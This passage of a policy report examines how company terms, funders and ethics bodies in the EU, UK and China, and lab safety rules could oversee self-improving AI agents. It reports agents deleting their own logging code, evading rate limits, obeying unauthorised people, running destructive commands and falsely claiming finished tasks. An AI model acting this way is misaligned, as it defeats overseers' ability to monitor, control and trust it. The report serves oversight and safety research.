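| Who selects projects | Company reviewers, every three months | Company reviewers, every month | Google, on a rolling basis | A company awards panel |
| What applicants disclose | Research question, planned use and institution | Team and research topic | Name, email, organisation, role and country (2024 form) | Four-page proposal on methods, data, timeline and computing needs |
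| Limits on use | OpenAI's policies and its ban on competing models | Anthropic's Usage Policy and its ban on competing products | Google's AI Principles and terms | No data that requires a non-disclosure agreement |
| How the company follows the work | May use prompts and outputs to enforce its policies | Measures how often an organisation's prompts break the rules | Expects publication and feedback | Expects reports of publications, talks and released code |
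| What happens on a breach | Warning or suspension, with an appeal to OpenAI | Standard enforcement, which can end in loss of access | No specific penalty on the programme's pages | Failure to report counts against future applications |

Both hardware programmes have become harder to enter. NVIDIA is not accepting new applications, according to its *Academic Grant Program* page. Google has closed an older sign-up form, *Accelerate your research with the TPU Research Cloud*, but still invites people to express interest.

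Companies mostly use the applications to check whether a project suits them and whether the applicant is genuine. NVIDIA's *Proposal Template* has questions about where a group stores its data and how many parameters its models have, but none about what an agent can edit or which networks it can reach. OpenAI's reviewers check that the topic fits the programme and that the applicant's institution is real.

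A company could add a risk check to its access terms. Anthropic's separate AI for Science programme, which offers up to $20,000 a month in credits, requires applicants to pass a biosecurity review, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*. Reviewing an agent's sandbox at the same stage would be a small change. However, Anthropic chooses the recipients at its "sole discretion", so nobody outside the company could insist on the check or see how strictly Anthropic applied it.

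None of the four programmes' pages restricts self-improvement by name, and neither does OpenAI's 2025 agreement. NVIDIA's call on agents comes closest to mentioning it, by inviting proposals for "iterative self-distillation, or self-play", in which a model learns from its own outputs or by competing against itself, and for agents that go beyond the limits of manual design.

### Competing-model clauses

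The clauses most likely to affect self-improving agents are meant to protect the companies' business. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers own the output of its models but may not use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, and the agreement doesn't define "compete".

An agent that changes only its scaffold probably doesn't break this clause, because the scaffold is Python code, not an AI model. An experiment that changes weights is more likely to break it. For example, a group might adapt the STaR method and repeatedly train an open-weight model on an OpenAI model's correct solutions to programming problems. The result might be a small model that nobody would pay for, or it might be good enough for some people to use instead of OpenAI's.

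The agreement has two exceptions. Customers may use output to fine-tune models through OpenAI's own service, so a group could run a loop that changes a model's weights there, though OpenAI could cut it off. They may also train models that mainly classify or organise data, if they don't distribute them. This might cover a model that judges whether an agent's new version is better than the last. But academics often publish such models so that others can check their results, and the exception would not apply if they published this one.

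Anthropic's clause is broader. Its commercial terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, bar customers from using its services to build "a competing product or service", including by training competing AI models, unless Anthropic approves. Anthropic's *K12 Terms* for schools contain the same words, and Anthropic had a nearly identical clause in early 2024. Because the clause covers products as well as models, it could apply to scaffolds. Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, so a group that uses Claude to build a better coding agent is arguably building a competing product. The group could answer that a research prototype isn't a product, but that is harder to argue if it releases the code for anyone to use.

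These clauses are a poor measure of danger. They could stop a group from training a harmless mathematics model while allowing an agent that learns to disable its own monitoring but competes with nobody. Whether a method is allowed also depends on whose model a group uses. In a second *Call for Proposals*, on model training, NVIDIA invites researchers to use large models to train smaller ones and asks them to use its own models wherever possible. A laboratory could therefore receive a grant for a method that would break its contract with another supplier if it used that supplier's model as the teacher.

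### Automated use, hacking and vetted access

A self-improving agent may send a model thousands of requests with nobody watching. Companies sell API access for automated use, so automation alone rarely breaches their terms. The terms are stricter for accounts meant for people. OpenAI's *Education Terms* forbid users to extract output automatically, so a student who used a script to run an agent through such an account would probably be breaking them.

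OpenAI's 2025 agreement also bans getting around rate limits and bypassing safety measures. An agent could do either without anyone planning it, and the university would still be responsible. For example, if an agent kept failing tasks because it had reached its rate limit, it might rewrite its scaffold to spread requests across several of the group's accounts, which would raise its benchmark score.

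Rules on hacking depend on what an agent does, whether or not it improves itself. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025), which took effect that September, announced new rules on cybersecurity and agents. They prohibit malicious attacks on computers and networks but allow people to look for vulnerabilities with the owner's consent, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. Researchers could therefore be allowed to run Fan and colleagues' CyberEvolver, a cybersecurity agent that revises its own scaffold, on their own test machines, but could breach the rules by running it on other people's machines without consent.

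For some sensitive work, companies also vet the customer. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to declare that their intake form is accurate and complete. Approved customers receive special credentials, and they must cover OpenAI's losses if someone uses those credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim. These terms give applicants good reason to be honest and careful, but vetting a person is less useful when that person gives the credentials to an agent that keeps rewriting itself.

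### Enforcement during a run

The main argument for relying on company terms is that a company can act while the agent is running. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets it suspend a customer for breaking the rules or to prevent a "security emergency", which includes any use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to give notice first, but can suspend access without notice where necessary. After a suspension, an agent that relies on OpenAI's models would fail at its next request, whereas suspending an NSF grant would leave the agent running.

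A company can also see requests from every version of an agent. If the fortieth version sent a request for help breaking into a server, the company's filters could catch it. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the power to act on what they find. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a machine-written summary, reports that Anthropic can warn, slow down, limit, suspend or terminate a customer it suspects of a violation. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), which gave safety researchers access to forthcoming models, let the company review prompts and outputs.

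This monitoring has large gaps. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents used commercial models to edit their code, so the edit that deleted the markers passed through a company's servers. But deleting a few lines of logging code looks like ordinary programming and breaks no obvious usage rule. The company also can't see whether the sandbox is secure, or what the code does after the model writes it.

Anthropic's enforcement thresholds are another weakness. The company tells grant recipients that it takes action when an organisation's prompts reach a certain rate of violations, so a single alarming request among thousands of routine ones might not trigger a response. Because Anthropic advises research programmes with many members to share one account, the rule could also cause researchers to lose access over another group's experiments.

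Chip suppliers have less to monitor, because research groups run their own models and the supplier doesn't handle each request. NVIDIA sends some recipients a physical machine, which would be harder to cut off than a cloud account. Google asks participants to share their research but accepts papers or blog posts as well as code, so a group could still withhold a dangerous agent.

### Private rules and the safe-harbour proposal

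One argument against leaving oversight to companies is that they control the decisions. Anthropic can reject an application to its access programme for any reason and doesn't explain its refusals. A researcher whom OpenAI suspends can appeal to OpenAI itself. Under the 2025 agreement, most unresolved disputes go to private arbitration, so other laboratories may never learn how the company interprets a clause. A university committee can be slow and inconsistent too, but its members work for the same institution as the researchers, who can at least argue for a change in the rules.

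Companies can also change the rules during a project. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires it to give at least thirty days' notice of changes that materially affect a customer, but OpenAI decides which changes those are, and others take effect when it posts them. Changes to its biology terms normally apply as soon as OpenAI posts them or gives notice, though not retrospectively. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) describes its examples as non-exhaustive, and Anthropic promises to add more as agents become more capable. Frequent updates are sensible for technology that changes this quickly, but they make it hard for a student to plan a two-year thesis around one company's model.

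Terms may also discourage research that makes the company look bad, as studies of self-improving agents easily can. For example, Zhang and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had invented the results of tests it never ran. A group measuring how often a model sabotages its own monitoring has to provoke the behaviour many times, and the company's filters may not distinguish the study from misuse.

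*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper argued that companies claimed to support independent research but did not make clear which tests would break their rules, so researchers were unsure whether to go ahead. Many were wary of red teaming OpenAI's models even though enforcement was often lax. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already paid people for reporting flaws, and some safe harbours existed, but these protected security research and left out other good-faith work.

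Companies have since adopted parts of this proposal, though not necessarily because of it. OpenAI lists misuse and red teaming among the subjects it wants its credits to support. But it still holds researchers who receive credits to its usage policies, and they can appeal a suspension only after it happens, when the interrupted experiment may already be useless.

Anthropic goes a little further. Its access programme doesn't exempt participants from the Usage Policy, but it offers researchers two alternatives. Those who study jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards, can apply to a programme that rewards finding them. Those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process. If the request is approved, Anthropic labels the account as exempt.

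The second route would suit a study of self-improving agents better than the first, but only people with a friend inside the company can use it, and determined critics are less likely to have one. Anthropic could open it to any university group that submits a plan like the one in the sample grant condition. The company would then label the group's account and, except in an emergency, contact the group before suspending the account. This would give researchers a practical reason to disclose risky experiments before starting them.

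## Ethics review in the EU, the UK and China that does not depend on human subjects

Company terms apply to a group only while it uses that company's models or chips. Public bodies in the EU, the UK and China raise ethical questions about AI research more generally, even when it studies no people. The EU does so when it awards grants, and the UK uses both grant terms and guidance. China has a national regulation that applies regardless of who funds the work.

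### Horizon Europe's ethics appraisal

Horizon Europe is the EU's main research funding programme for 2021 to 2027, and the UK rejoined it in 2024. The EU AI Act exempts most systems built only for research, so a grant application may be the one point at which the EU has a say over a university's self-improving agent. The appraisal has six stages:

1. Applicants fill in a table of ethics issues. For each "yes", they explain in a self-assessment how they will deal with the issue.
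2. Scientific experts evaluate the proposal. If it involves AI, they must also assess the system's technical robustness.
3. Ethics experts screen the proposals that the Commission is likely to fund, including those on the reserve list.
4. A panel carries out a fuller assessment where the screening finds serious or complex issues.
5. The Commission writes any ethics requirements into the grant agreement.
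6. Once the work is under way, the Commission can check or review selected projects.

Horizon Europe, like Stanford, reviews scientific merit first. It assesses ethics only if a project has been accepted for funding, according to the University of Zurich's *Ethics Assessment in Horizon Europe* (2025). The European Commission's presentation *The Ethics Appraisal Scheme in Horizon Europe* (2021) describes a shift towards a risk-based approach, so an ordinary AI project may never reach an ethics panel.

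A group proposing something like the Darwin Gödel Machine would have to answer "yes" to the table's question on AI, though it could answer "no" to most of the others, which start with embryos, human participants and human tissue. ESE's *Artificial Intelligence*, written for hormone researchers, quotes the AI question as covering "the development, deployment and/or use of Artificial Intelligence". Applicants who answer "yes" must explain whether the work could raise concerns about human rights and values, and how they will address them. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) applies this even to projects that use AI without developing any, because the way people deploy a system can change the ethical issues it raises.

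The guide's more detailed questions cover discrimination, influence on human decisions, harm to society or the environment, and weapons, for plausible alternative uses as well as the intended one. This is almost the reverse of the Common Rule, under which IRBs should ignore the long-range effects of applying what a study finds. A European group should therefore consider the possibility that somebody would use its coding agent to break into computers. However, none of the questions concerns a system's ability to change itself, so a group could answer all of them without mentioning the self-improvement loop.

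The answers for a sandboxed coding agent might look like this:

| Subject | Likely answer | Likely consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human participants | No | None |
| Personal data | Yes, if the benchmark contains usernames, which EU law can treat as personal data even on a public website | A short account of how the group handles the data |
| Environment, health and safety | No | None |
| AI | Yes | A self-assessment and an expert opinion on robustness |
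| Misuse of results | Arguable for a general coding agent, and yes for one that learns to hack | Possible security review |

The last row falls partly outside the ethics system. Potential misuse is relevant to every kind of project, but *Research ethics in Horizon Europe*, guidance from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), directs dual-use concerns to the programme's separate security provisions. An ethics expert might therefore expect a security reviewer to deal with hacking, while the security reviewer concentrates on classified information or weapons, so someone would have to make sure that one of them examined the agent.

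I expect a project like the Darwin Gödel Machine would pass the screening with few or no conditions, because it has no users and affects nobody's rights during the run. Reviewers would be more likely to scrutinize CyberEvolver, Fan and colleagues' cybersecurity agent.

The robustness assessment is probably more useful for self-improving agents than the questions about rights. Karatzas (2022), who led the Commission's research ethics team, defined robustness to include resistance to attack, general safety, reliability and a fallback plan. A scientific evaluator could reasonably mark down a proposal that lets an agent edit its own monitoring. The ethics experts then consider that judgement, so they do not have to inspect a sandbox without technical help. But robustness is only part of the score for scientific excellence, so an exciting proposal with a weak sandbox might still score well.

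In the same guide, the European Commission tells applicants to start thinking about ethics while they design the proposal. Its *Ethics by design and ethics of use approaches for artificial intelligence* gives more detailed advice and divides development into phases, from setting objectives to testing the finished system. A self-improving agent repeats the design and testing phases by itself, perhaps dozens of times. A group could follow the advice by repeating the ethical checks too, but the Commission does not make its approach mandatory.

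Requirements in the grant agreement are mandatory. The ethics experts could, for example, require the group to submit a containment plan before the first run or appoint an independent ethics adviser. If a group breaks the general ethics rules in Article 14 of the standard agreement and its Annex 5, the Commission can reduce, suspend or terminate the grant. Under the Horizon Europe regulation, it must reject or end a project that turns out to be ethically unacceptable. As with an NSF grant, these measures affect only the funding, and the university remains responsible for shutting down the agent.

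There is little public evidence of how well the appraisal works for AI. The Commission does not appear to publish how many projects reach a full assessment because of the AI question, or how many change their plans as a result. Individual cases can also be hard to examine. iBorderCtrl, a project under an earlier EU programme, tested an AI system meant to detect lies from travellers' faces. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents, including ethics reports, but won only partial access in 2021 and lost his appeal in 2023. Outsiders might have as much trouble learning what conditions the Commission had set for an agent's sandbox.

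### Responsible innovation in the UK

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds much of Britain's academic computer science. In 2013 it adopted a framework for responsible innovation, called AREA after its four steps:

- **Anticipate** the effects the research might have, including unintended ones.
- **Reflect** on the purposes and assumptions behind it, and on what remains uncertain.
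- **Engage** other people in discussing these questions.
- **Act** on the answers by changing the research where necessary.

The fourth step distinguishes AREA from a written statement of risks. For example, a group that anticipates that its agent may tamper with the logs should move them before the run, even if the experiment has no human subjects.

EPSRC had already dealt with an experiment of that kind. In 2011 the SPICE project planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon a kilometre above the ground, to test equipment that might one day cool the climate by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The water was harmless, but many people objected to where the research might lead.

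The research councils required the test to pass a "stage gate", a review partway through a funded project. An independent panel assessed the test's safety, its compliance with regulations, and the team's plans for explaining it, reviewing its possible applications and finding out what the public thought. The panel was satisfied with the safety and compliance but wanted more work on the plans. The councils postponed the test, and in 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, partly because of concerns about a patent application. Other parts of the project continued.

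SPICE is good evidence that a funder can delay one experiment without cancelling a whole grant, even when the immediate danger is slight. A funder could place a stage gate after a short first run of a self-improving agent, as suggested for Stanford's grants. But the research councils set up the SPICE gate for one controversial project, and AREA does not provide a similar gate for every EPSRC project.

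EPSRC expects universities and researchers to follow AREA but lets them decide how. A group that ignored it would probably not break a grant term. The expectation has more force at the application stage. The standard application of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body since 2018, includes a section on ethics and responsible innovation. Applicants who see no issues must explain why. Assessors consider whether applicants have identified the relevant issues and how they will manage them. A poor answer could therefore lead to rejection, but only by making the application less competitive, because UKRI has no separate panel for the ethics of AI projects.

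UKRI's policy on good research practice leaves most project oversight to universities. Its separate policy on generative AI covers the use of AI to write or assess funding applications, so it does not address agent experiments.

UKRI's standard grant terms make the university responsible for identifying ethical issues and bringing them to the relevant approval body. Work that needs approval must not start without it. The terms call for a broad reading of "ethical issues" that includes possible damage to the environment as well as risks to participants. UKRI can suspend or end a grant if the university breaks the terms.

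Under UKRI's condition, a university must get approval if a relevant body requires it, but there may be no such body for self-improving agents. A university might therefore comply without arranging any review. It could instead tell its research ethics committee to review certain agent experiments, and starting one without approval would then breach the grant as well as the university's own rules.

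Control over computing access is a second way to enforce conditions on these experiments. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers time on public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The host universities run the machines and can stop a program or close an account without waiting for a UKRI grant decision. Users also depend on Janet, the national academic network, whose acceptable-use policy forbids breaking into other systems. If an agent tried to do so, its research group could lose access to the machine, regardless of what the original proposal promised.

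These rules deal with misconduct on a machine or network, so they would not ordinarily lead anyone to examine a self-improvement loop before it ran. There is no known AIRR condition specifically on self-modifying software, and no known public case of AIRR refusing or stopping such a project. There also seems to be no survey, like Stanford's, of whether AREA has changed the design of AI experiments. The strongest British evidence is still SPICE, which did not involve AI.

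### China's general ethics measures

China goes furthest towards making prior review a general duty. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), issued by ten government and academic bodies, took effect on 1 December 2023. They cover research on people and laboratory animals, as well as work that involves neither but "may pose ethical risks and challenges" to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The Common Rule has no equivalent for this last category.

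Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own projects. An institution must set up a committee if it works in fields such as AI, medicine or the life sciences and its research touches "sensitive" ethical areas. The measures do not define "sensitive". A committee needs at least seven members, including scientific peers, specialists in subjects such as ethics and law, and people from other institutions. An institution without a suitable committee must commission an outside one to review its projects.

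The project leader first assesses the ethical risks and applies to the committee if the work falls within the measures. The application must describe the risks, how the group will control them and what it will do in an emergency. For work on algorithms, the committee considers whether the system is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and at least two-thirds of the members present must support the decision. If the risks are no greater than those of everyday life, two members can review the project instead.

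A researcher could honestly conclude that a coding agent in a sandbox poses none of the listed risks, and never apply for review. It might become clear whether that decision was right only if something went wrong. Yin and colleagues' Gödel Agent, which rewrites its own update procedure, appeared in 2024, after the measures took effect. Some of its authors were at Peking University, but it is unclear whether a committee reviewed the work or needed to.

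Seven types of research require a second review by outside experts. Four are biological or medical, such as altering human germ cells and testing brain implants on patients. The other three involve computing:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide what people think
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or personal health

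The university's committee reviews such a project first. A provincial authority or national ministry then organises a panel that includes at least five leading scientists in the field and specialists in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the university's committee cannot take part in this second review. The panel normally has 30 days to respond, and two-thirds of all its experts must support the result. After approval, the university has 30 days to register the project on a national platform, with its plan and the results of both reviews. Each March, the university reports on its committee's work and on any projects from the list.

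The Darwin Gödel Machine was highly autonomous, but autonomy alone would not put it on the list. It made decisions about Python code, and a mistake would ordinarily cause a failed test. A self-improving agent built to run hospital equipment would be a much clearer candidate for the list.

An agent that learns to attack computers is harder to classify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the last item as involving "safety", but the Chinese word, *anquan*, can also mean security. An authority could therefore read the item broadly enough to cover CyberEvolver. It could also decide that "decision systems" means systems such as self-driving cars, which would exclude an experimental hacking tool.

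### The AI-specific measures of 2026

China's government published draft ethics measures specifically for AI in August 2025 and has since finalised them. The text in *清风物语* (2026), a staff newsletter on integrity from the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, has an issue date of 20 March 2026 and took effect that day. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* dates the measures' release to 2 April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "guideline", which may make them sound more optional than they are. Universities have to meet the requirements, although the measures are still officially a trial.

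The new measures keep most of the earlier procedure, and the 2023 rules apply to anything they do not cover. Applicants must now say much more about the AI system itself, including how their algorithms work, where the data comes from, how they will test the system, what they expect to produce and who will use it. They must also explain how they will monitor risks and respond to emergencies.

Several of the review questions apply well to self-improving agents. Under controllability, the committee considers whether users can guide the system and intervene in its basic operation, whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, and whether the group has a plan to monitor it continuously. Under traceability, the committee considers whether logs clearly record what happens to the data, algorithms, model and system at every stage.

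An experiment in which the agent can delete its own logging code would do badly on both. Unlike the European form, these questions would naturally lead reviewers to the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found.

The project leader must also report changes in ethical risk promptly. If an agent gained the ability to contact outside computers, the group would fairly clearly have to go back to the committee. For smaller changes, the group would have to decide whether the risk had really changed. If it reported every change, an agent that rewrites itself hourly could generate more reports than a committee would read. The group and the committee could avoid this by agreeing in advance on which changes matter, but the measures do not require them to.

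Ordinary follow-up reviews would come too late for most of these experiments. Committees normally review an approved project at least once every 12 months, or every six months if it is on the list, while runs of the Darwin and Mendel Gödel Machines finished within weeks. If a project needed both levels of prior review, the 60 days allowed for them could be much longer than the experiment.

Anyone unhappy with a decision has three working days to appeal. If the appeal has good grounds, the committee must decide again within seven working days. The same committee hears the appeal, so a researcher may have little chance of reversing the decision.

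*加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an explanation by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), says that the same three kinds of AI work need expert re-review as in 2023. However, a project can skip the re-review if another system of registration or approval, such as the one for generative AI services, already includes ethical requirements. MIIT presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. An unreleased university prototype would probably not qualify, because it isn't a service and may have nothing to register, so in this respect a laboratory experiment could get more ethical review than a commercial product.

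The measures also allow provinces and ministries to set up service centres that review projects for other institutions. A small university could use one instead of finding its own AI specialists. A centre may carry out the first review or the expert re-review of a project, but not both. A centre that depends on fees or repeat business might still hesitate to reject a client's project.

### Chinese committees in practice

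Most Chinese universities with large biomedical projects already have an ethics committee. Xia, Wang and Ge (2026), in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, surveyed 313 institutions between May and July 2024. They found committees at 86.9% of the 99 universities and all 53 medical institutions, but at only 19.1% of the 89 companies. Ten of the universities' 86 committees had fewer than the required seven members.

These figures probably overstate how ready universities are to review AI. The researchers sent the questionnaire to institutions that had led or joined national projects on biomedicine and public health, and the people who ran the committees or ethics offices answered it. The committees had many biomedical members but few from ethics, law or sociology. A committee used to clinical trials might meet all the formal requirements and still have nobody who could tell whether a sandbox was secure.

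Xia and colleagues also found that follow-up relied too heavily on tracking procedures and reporting problems afterwards, although 88.5% of the institutions said they monitored ethical risk in some way. Some institutions also complained of inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and a shortage of trained reviewers.

Zhao (2025) is more critical, arguing in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* that ethics review in China is often a formality. He attributes this to confusion about the purpose of AI ethics review, which leaves its scope, standards and procedures vague. He would require review committees only for sensitive research, and would consider their findings together with a separate assessment of safety risks. That division makes sense for self-improving agents because judging whether a project is worth doing requires different experts from judging whether its sandbox works.

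Both works predate the final AI measures, and the evidence since then is mostly of plans. In May 2026 the government started a pilot programme in provinces with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Its tasks include helping institutions set up committees, carrying out reviews and turning the experience into technical standards. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) describes preparations for a review centre at a research institute under the industry ministry. No Chinese committee is publicly known to have approved, changed or stopped a self-improving agent experiment.

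### The three systems compared

| | EU | UK | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Application for Horizon Europe funding, with a "yes" on AI | Application for UKRI funding or AIRR computing time | Research that may pose a listed ethical risk, whoever funds it |
| Who reviews | Scientific evaluators, then independent ethics experts | UKRI's assessors, the university, and the host for computing | University committee or service centre, plus an outside panel for listed work |
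| Power to stop work | The Commission can withhold, suspend or end the grant | UKRI can suspend or end the grant, and the host can end a computing job | The committee can suspend or terminate the research itself |
| Follow-up | Grant reporting, with checks on selected projects | Grant reporting and university oversight, with monitoring by the computing host | Normally at least every 12 months, or every six for listed work |

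China's ethics committees have the broadest legal power, but Britain's computing hosts may be able to act fastest. A Chinese university could have both advantages if it gave its computing centre a copy of the committee's conditions and the authority to enforce them over a weekend.

The penalties are less unusual than the power to stop work. According to SESEC, the 2026 measures create no separate penalties for AI ethics violations, so the authorities rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific research. The 2023 measures do list specific violations, including starting without approval, going beyond the approved plan and forging review documents. A group that let an agent change more than its application described could unintentionally go beyond its approved plan.

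All three systems depend heavily on what researchers disclose. A European applicant can answer the AI question without describing the self-improvement loop, a British one can explain that there are no ethical issues, and a Chinese project leader can decide that the work does not need review. A direct question about self-modification, like the one suggested for NAIRR, would make self-improvement harder to leave out. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the answer mattered, but they would know which projects to look at.

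China's 2023 measures require international projects to pass the ethics reviews prescribed in each partner's country. "Gödel Agent" was written by researchers in China and the United States. In the United States, an experiment on a coding agent with no human subjects would normally need no IRB approval, so if a similar project fell within the Chinese measures, the Chinese committee might be the only body to review it. But the 2026 measures cover work carried out within the People's Republic, a phrase that excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to a note in CSET's translation of the draft. If the agent ran on a server in the United States, the partners would first have to settle which parts of the project took place in China.

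## The case for laboratory safety rules on running agents

US workplace rules require laboratories that handle hazardous chemicals to keep a written safety plan, appoint someone to oversee it, and decide in advance which procedures need permission. Other work can go ahead under the standing rules, and a chemist doesn't need an ethics committee's approval to use a flammable solvent. Universities run their networks in much the same way. The information-security office disconnects an infected computer without asking whether the research on it was worthwhile.

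The argument for applying laboratory safety rules to self-improving agents is that the most urgent questions during a run are practical, such as what the agent can reach and who can stop it. An ethics committee has to guess what the agent will become, whereas a rule that keeps it off the internet works the same way for every version.

### Safeguards that researchers choose for themselves

Some groups already follow rules of this kind, although nobody requires them to. Liu and colleagues report that they ran the Mendel Gödel Machine's self-modification and testing inside containers, which are isolated software environments on a host computer. The containers had no network access, and the agents could read the host's files but not change them. The group adopted this setup from earlier experiments with archives of agents.

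The proponents of laboratory safety rules want a fresh review before anyone uses a self-improving agent outside its sandbox, because a bad edit to such an agent can persist in its descendants. They are most concerned about access to live systems, outside services and storage beyond the container, where unintended changes could spread and be hard to trace or reverse. They don't specify who should carry out the review.

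All of this comes from the group's own account. The group's code is public, so readers can check how the program sets up its containers, but not whether every run used the same settings. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did no dedicated safety audit of the agents that the run produced. A university rule would matter most for groups that take less care than this one.

### Agents with email and a shell

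Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, chose much looser conditions. Many of them were at Northeastern University, and others were at universities including Harvard, MIT and Stanford. They set up six agents, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 using them and trying to make them fail.

Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a commercial data centre. This kept it away from the researchers' personal files, but it could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights. It had an email account and could talk to people, and sometimes to other agents, on the chat service Discord. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that stores an agent's instructions and memory in text files that the agent can edit.

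No benchmark measured whether those edits improved the agents, so the agents only loosely count as self-improving. But an agent that can rewrite its own instructions and email strangers is an obvious candidate for a safety rule, whether or not anyone measures its improvement.

The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used computing resources without limit. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. One agent tried to keep a secret by disabling its own email program, because it had no tool for deleting a message. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed that it hadn't.

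These cases don't show how often such failures happen. The researchers were looking for failures, and Shapira and colleagues point out that a single example can be enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. They also describe failed attacks, including one in which an agent refused to help fake an email's sender. Because humans started most of the agents' actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run, the study is weak evidence that agents cause damage when left alone. It is much better evidence that a virtual machine offers little protection if the agent inside it has an inbox and follows instructions from anyone who writes to it.

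A human-subjects review board could have asked about the twenty researchers, or about strangers who might receive emails, but it would have had no particular reason to ask why an agent needed administrator rights.

### What a university rule could contain

A university could fit the main requirements on one page. The following is an illustration:

1. One senior member of the group is responsible for the agent.
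2. The group registers the agent with the information-security office before the first run.
3. The agent runs in isolation, except for connections that the group has listed.
4. The agent has its own credentials, which open only what the task requires and soon expire.
5. The group caps what the agent can spend on models and computing.
6. A system that the agent cannot alter records its actions and stores every version.
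7. At least two people can stop the run, and they have tested the procedure.
8. The group reports incidents and near misses to the university within a day.

Most of this is ordinary computer security, and governments have started to adapt it to agents. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, with agents' identity, authorisation and security as its priorities. Its cybersecurity centre released a concept paper on identity and authorisation the same month, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

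On 16 October NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists limited access, single-use machines, and a monitored gateway that allows only approved connections. The agencies advise operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

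The practices are meant mainly for companies with highly capable, unreleased systems, so some would be excessive for a doctoral student with a small open-weight model. These include the recommendations that senior leaders be satisfied with the risk before each run starts and that companies use independent outside auditors. A university could keep the technical controls and reserve those steps for its riskiest projects.

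Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute wrote guidance on containing agents for Canada's AI safety institute, which published it in late 2026. The guidance covers how to keep agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks, and organisations can adapt it to their own level of risk, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*. The Vector Institute also helped fund the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the advice comes from within the community building these agents.

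A Canadian university would still have to turn the guidance into its own rule. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute says on its website that it funds outside research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, so it might be able to help by requiring the researchers it funds to follow the guidance. This would reach only a small share of projects.

### Responsibility, isolation and credentials

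The responsible person should have authority over the project, and so should usually be the professor rather than the student who starts the run. Similarly, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends that accountable public servants make the final decisions and authorise any action with serious consequences.

Written safety rules can fail when no one makes sure people follow them. In 2008 a fire in a UCLA chemistry laboratory fatally burned a research assistant who was not wearing a lab coat. University inspectors had noticed missing lab coats there two months earlier, but the laboratory had not fixed the problem. Prosecutors later charged the professor who ran the laboratory and the university's governing board, and both settled. A register of agents would likewise achieve little unless someone visits some of the registered groups and returns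 to check whether they have fixed any problems.

Isolating agents by default avoids the need for a person to approve each action. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. The percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But nobody will read thousands of requests from an agent that runs for two weeks, and a blocked connection stays blocked without anyone watching.

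A few actions, such as sending an email outside the university, may still justify a human decision. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on agents. CyberScoop reports that the agencies want a human to approve high-impact actions and the system's designers to decide which actions those are. If the agent could decide this itself, an edit to its own instructions might remove the need for approval.

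A student who runs an agent under her own login may accidentally give it access to her email, her group's shared files and anything else she can open. Giving the agent its own short-lived credentials prevents this and lets the university cancel the agent's access without locking the student out. The five agencies also advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

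A spending cap is the simplest item on the list. A Darwin Gödel Machine run that went to plan cost about $22,000, and some agents in Shapira and colleagues' study got stuck in loops that wasted resources. If the model company or computing centre enforces the cap, it limits spending even when nobody has noticed the problem.

### Records, stopping and reporting

The agents that reported unfinished tasks as finished are a good reason to keep records separate from those an agent produces. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recommends relying on logs from the systems an agent contacts and treating the agent's own account as a claim to check. The writer is a security executive whose company sells security services, but the advice is sound.

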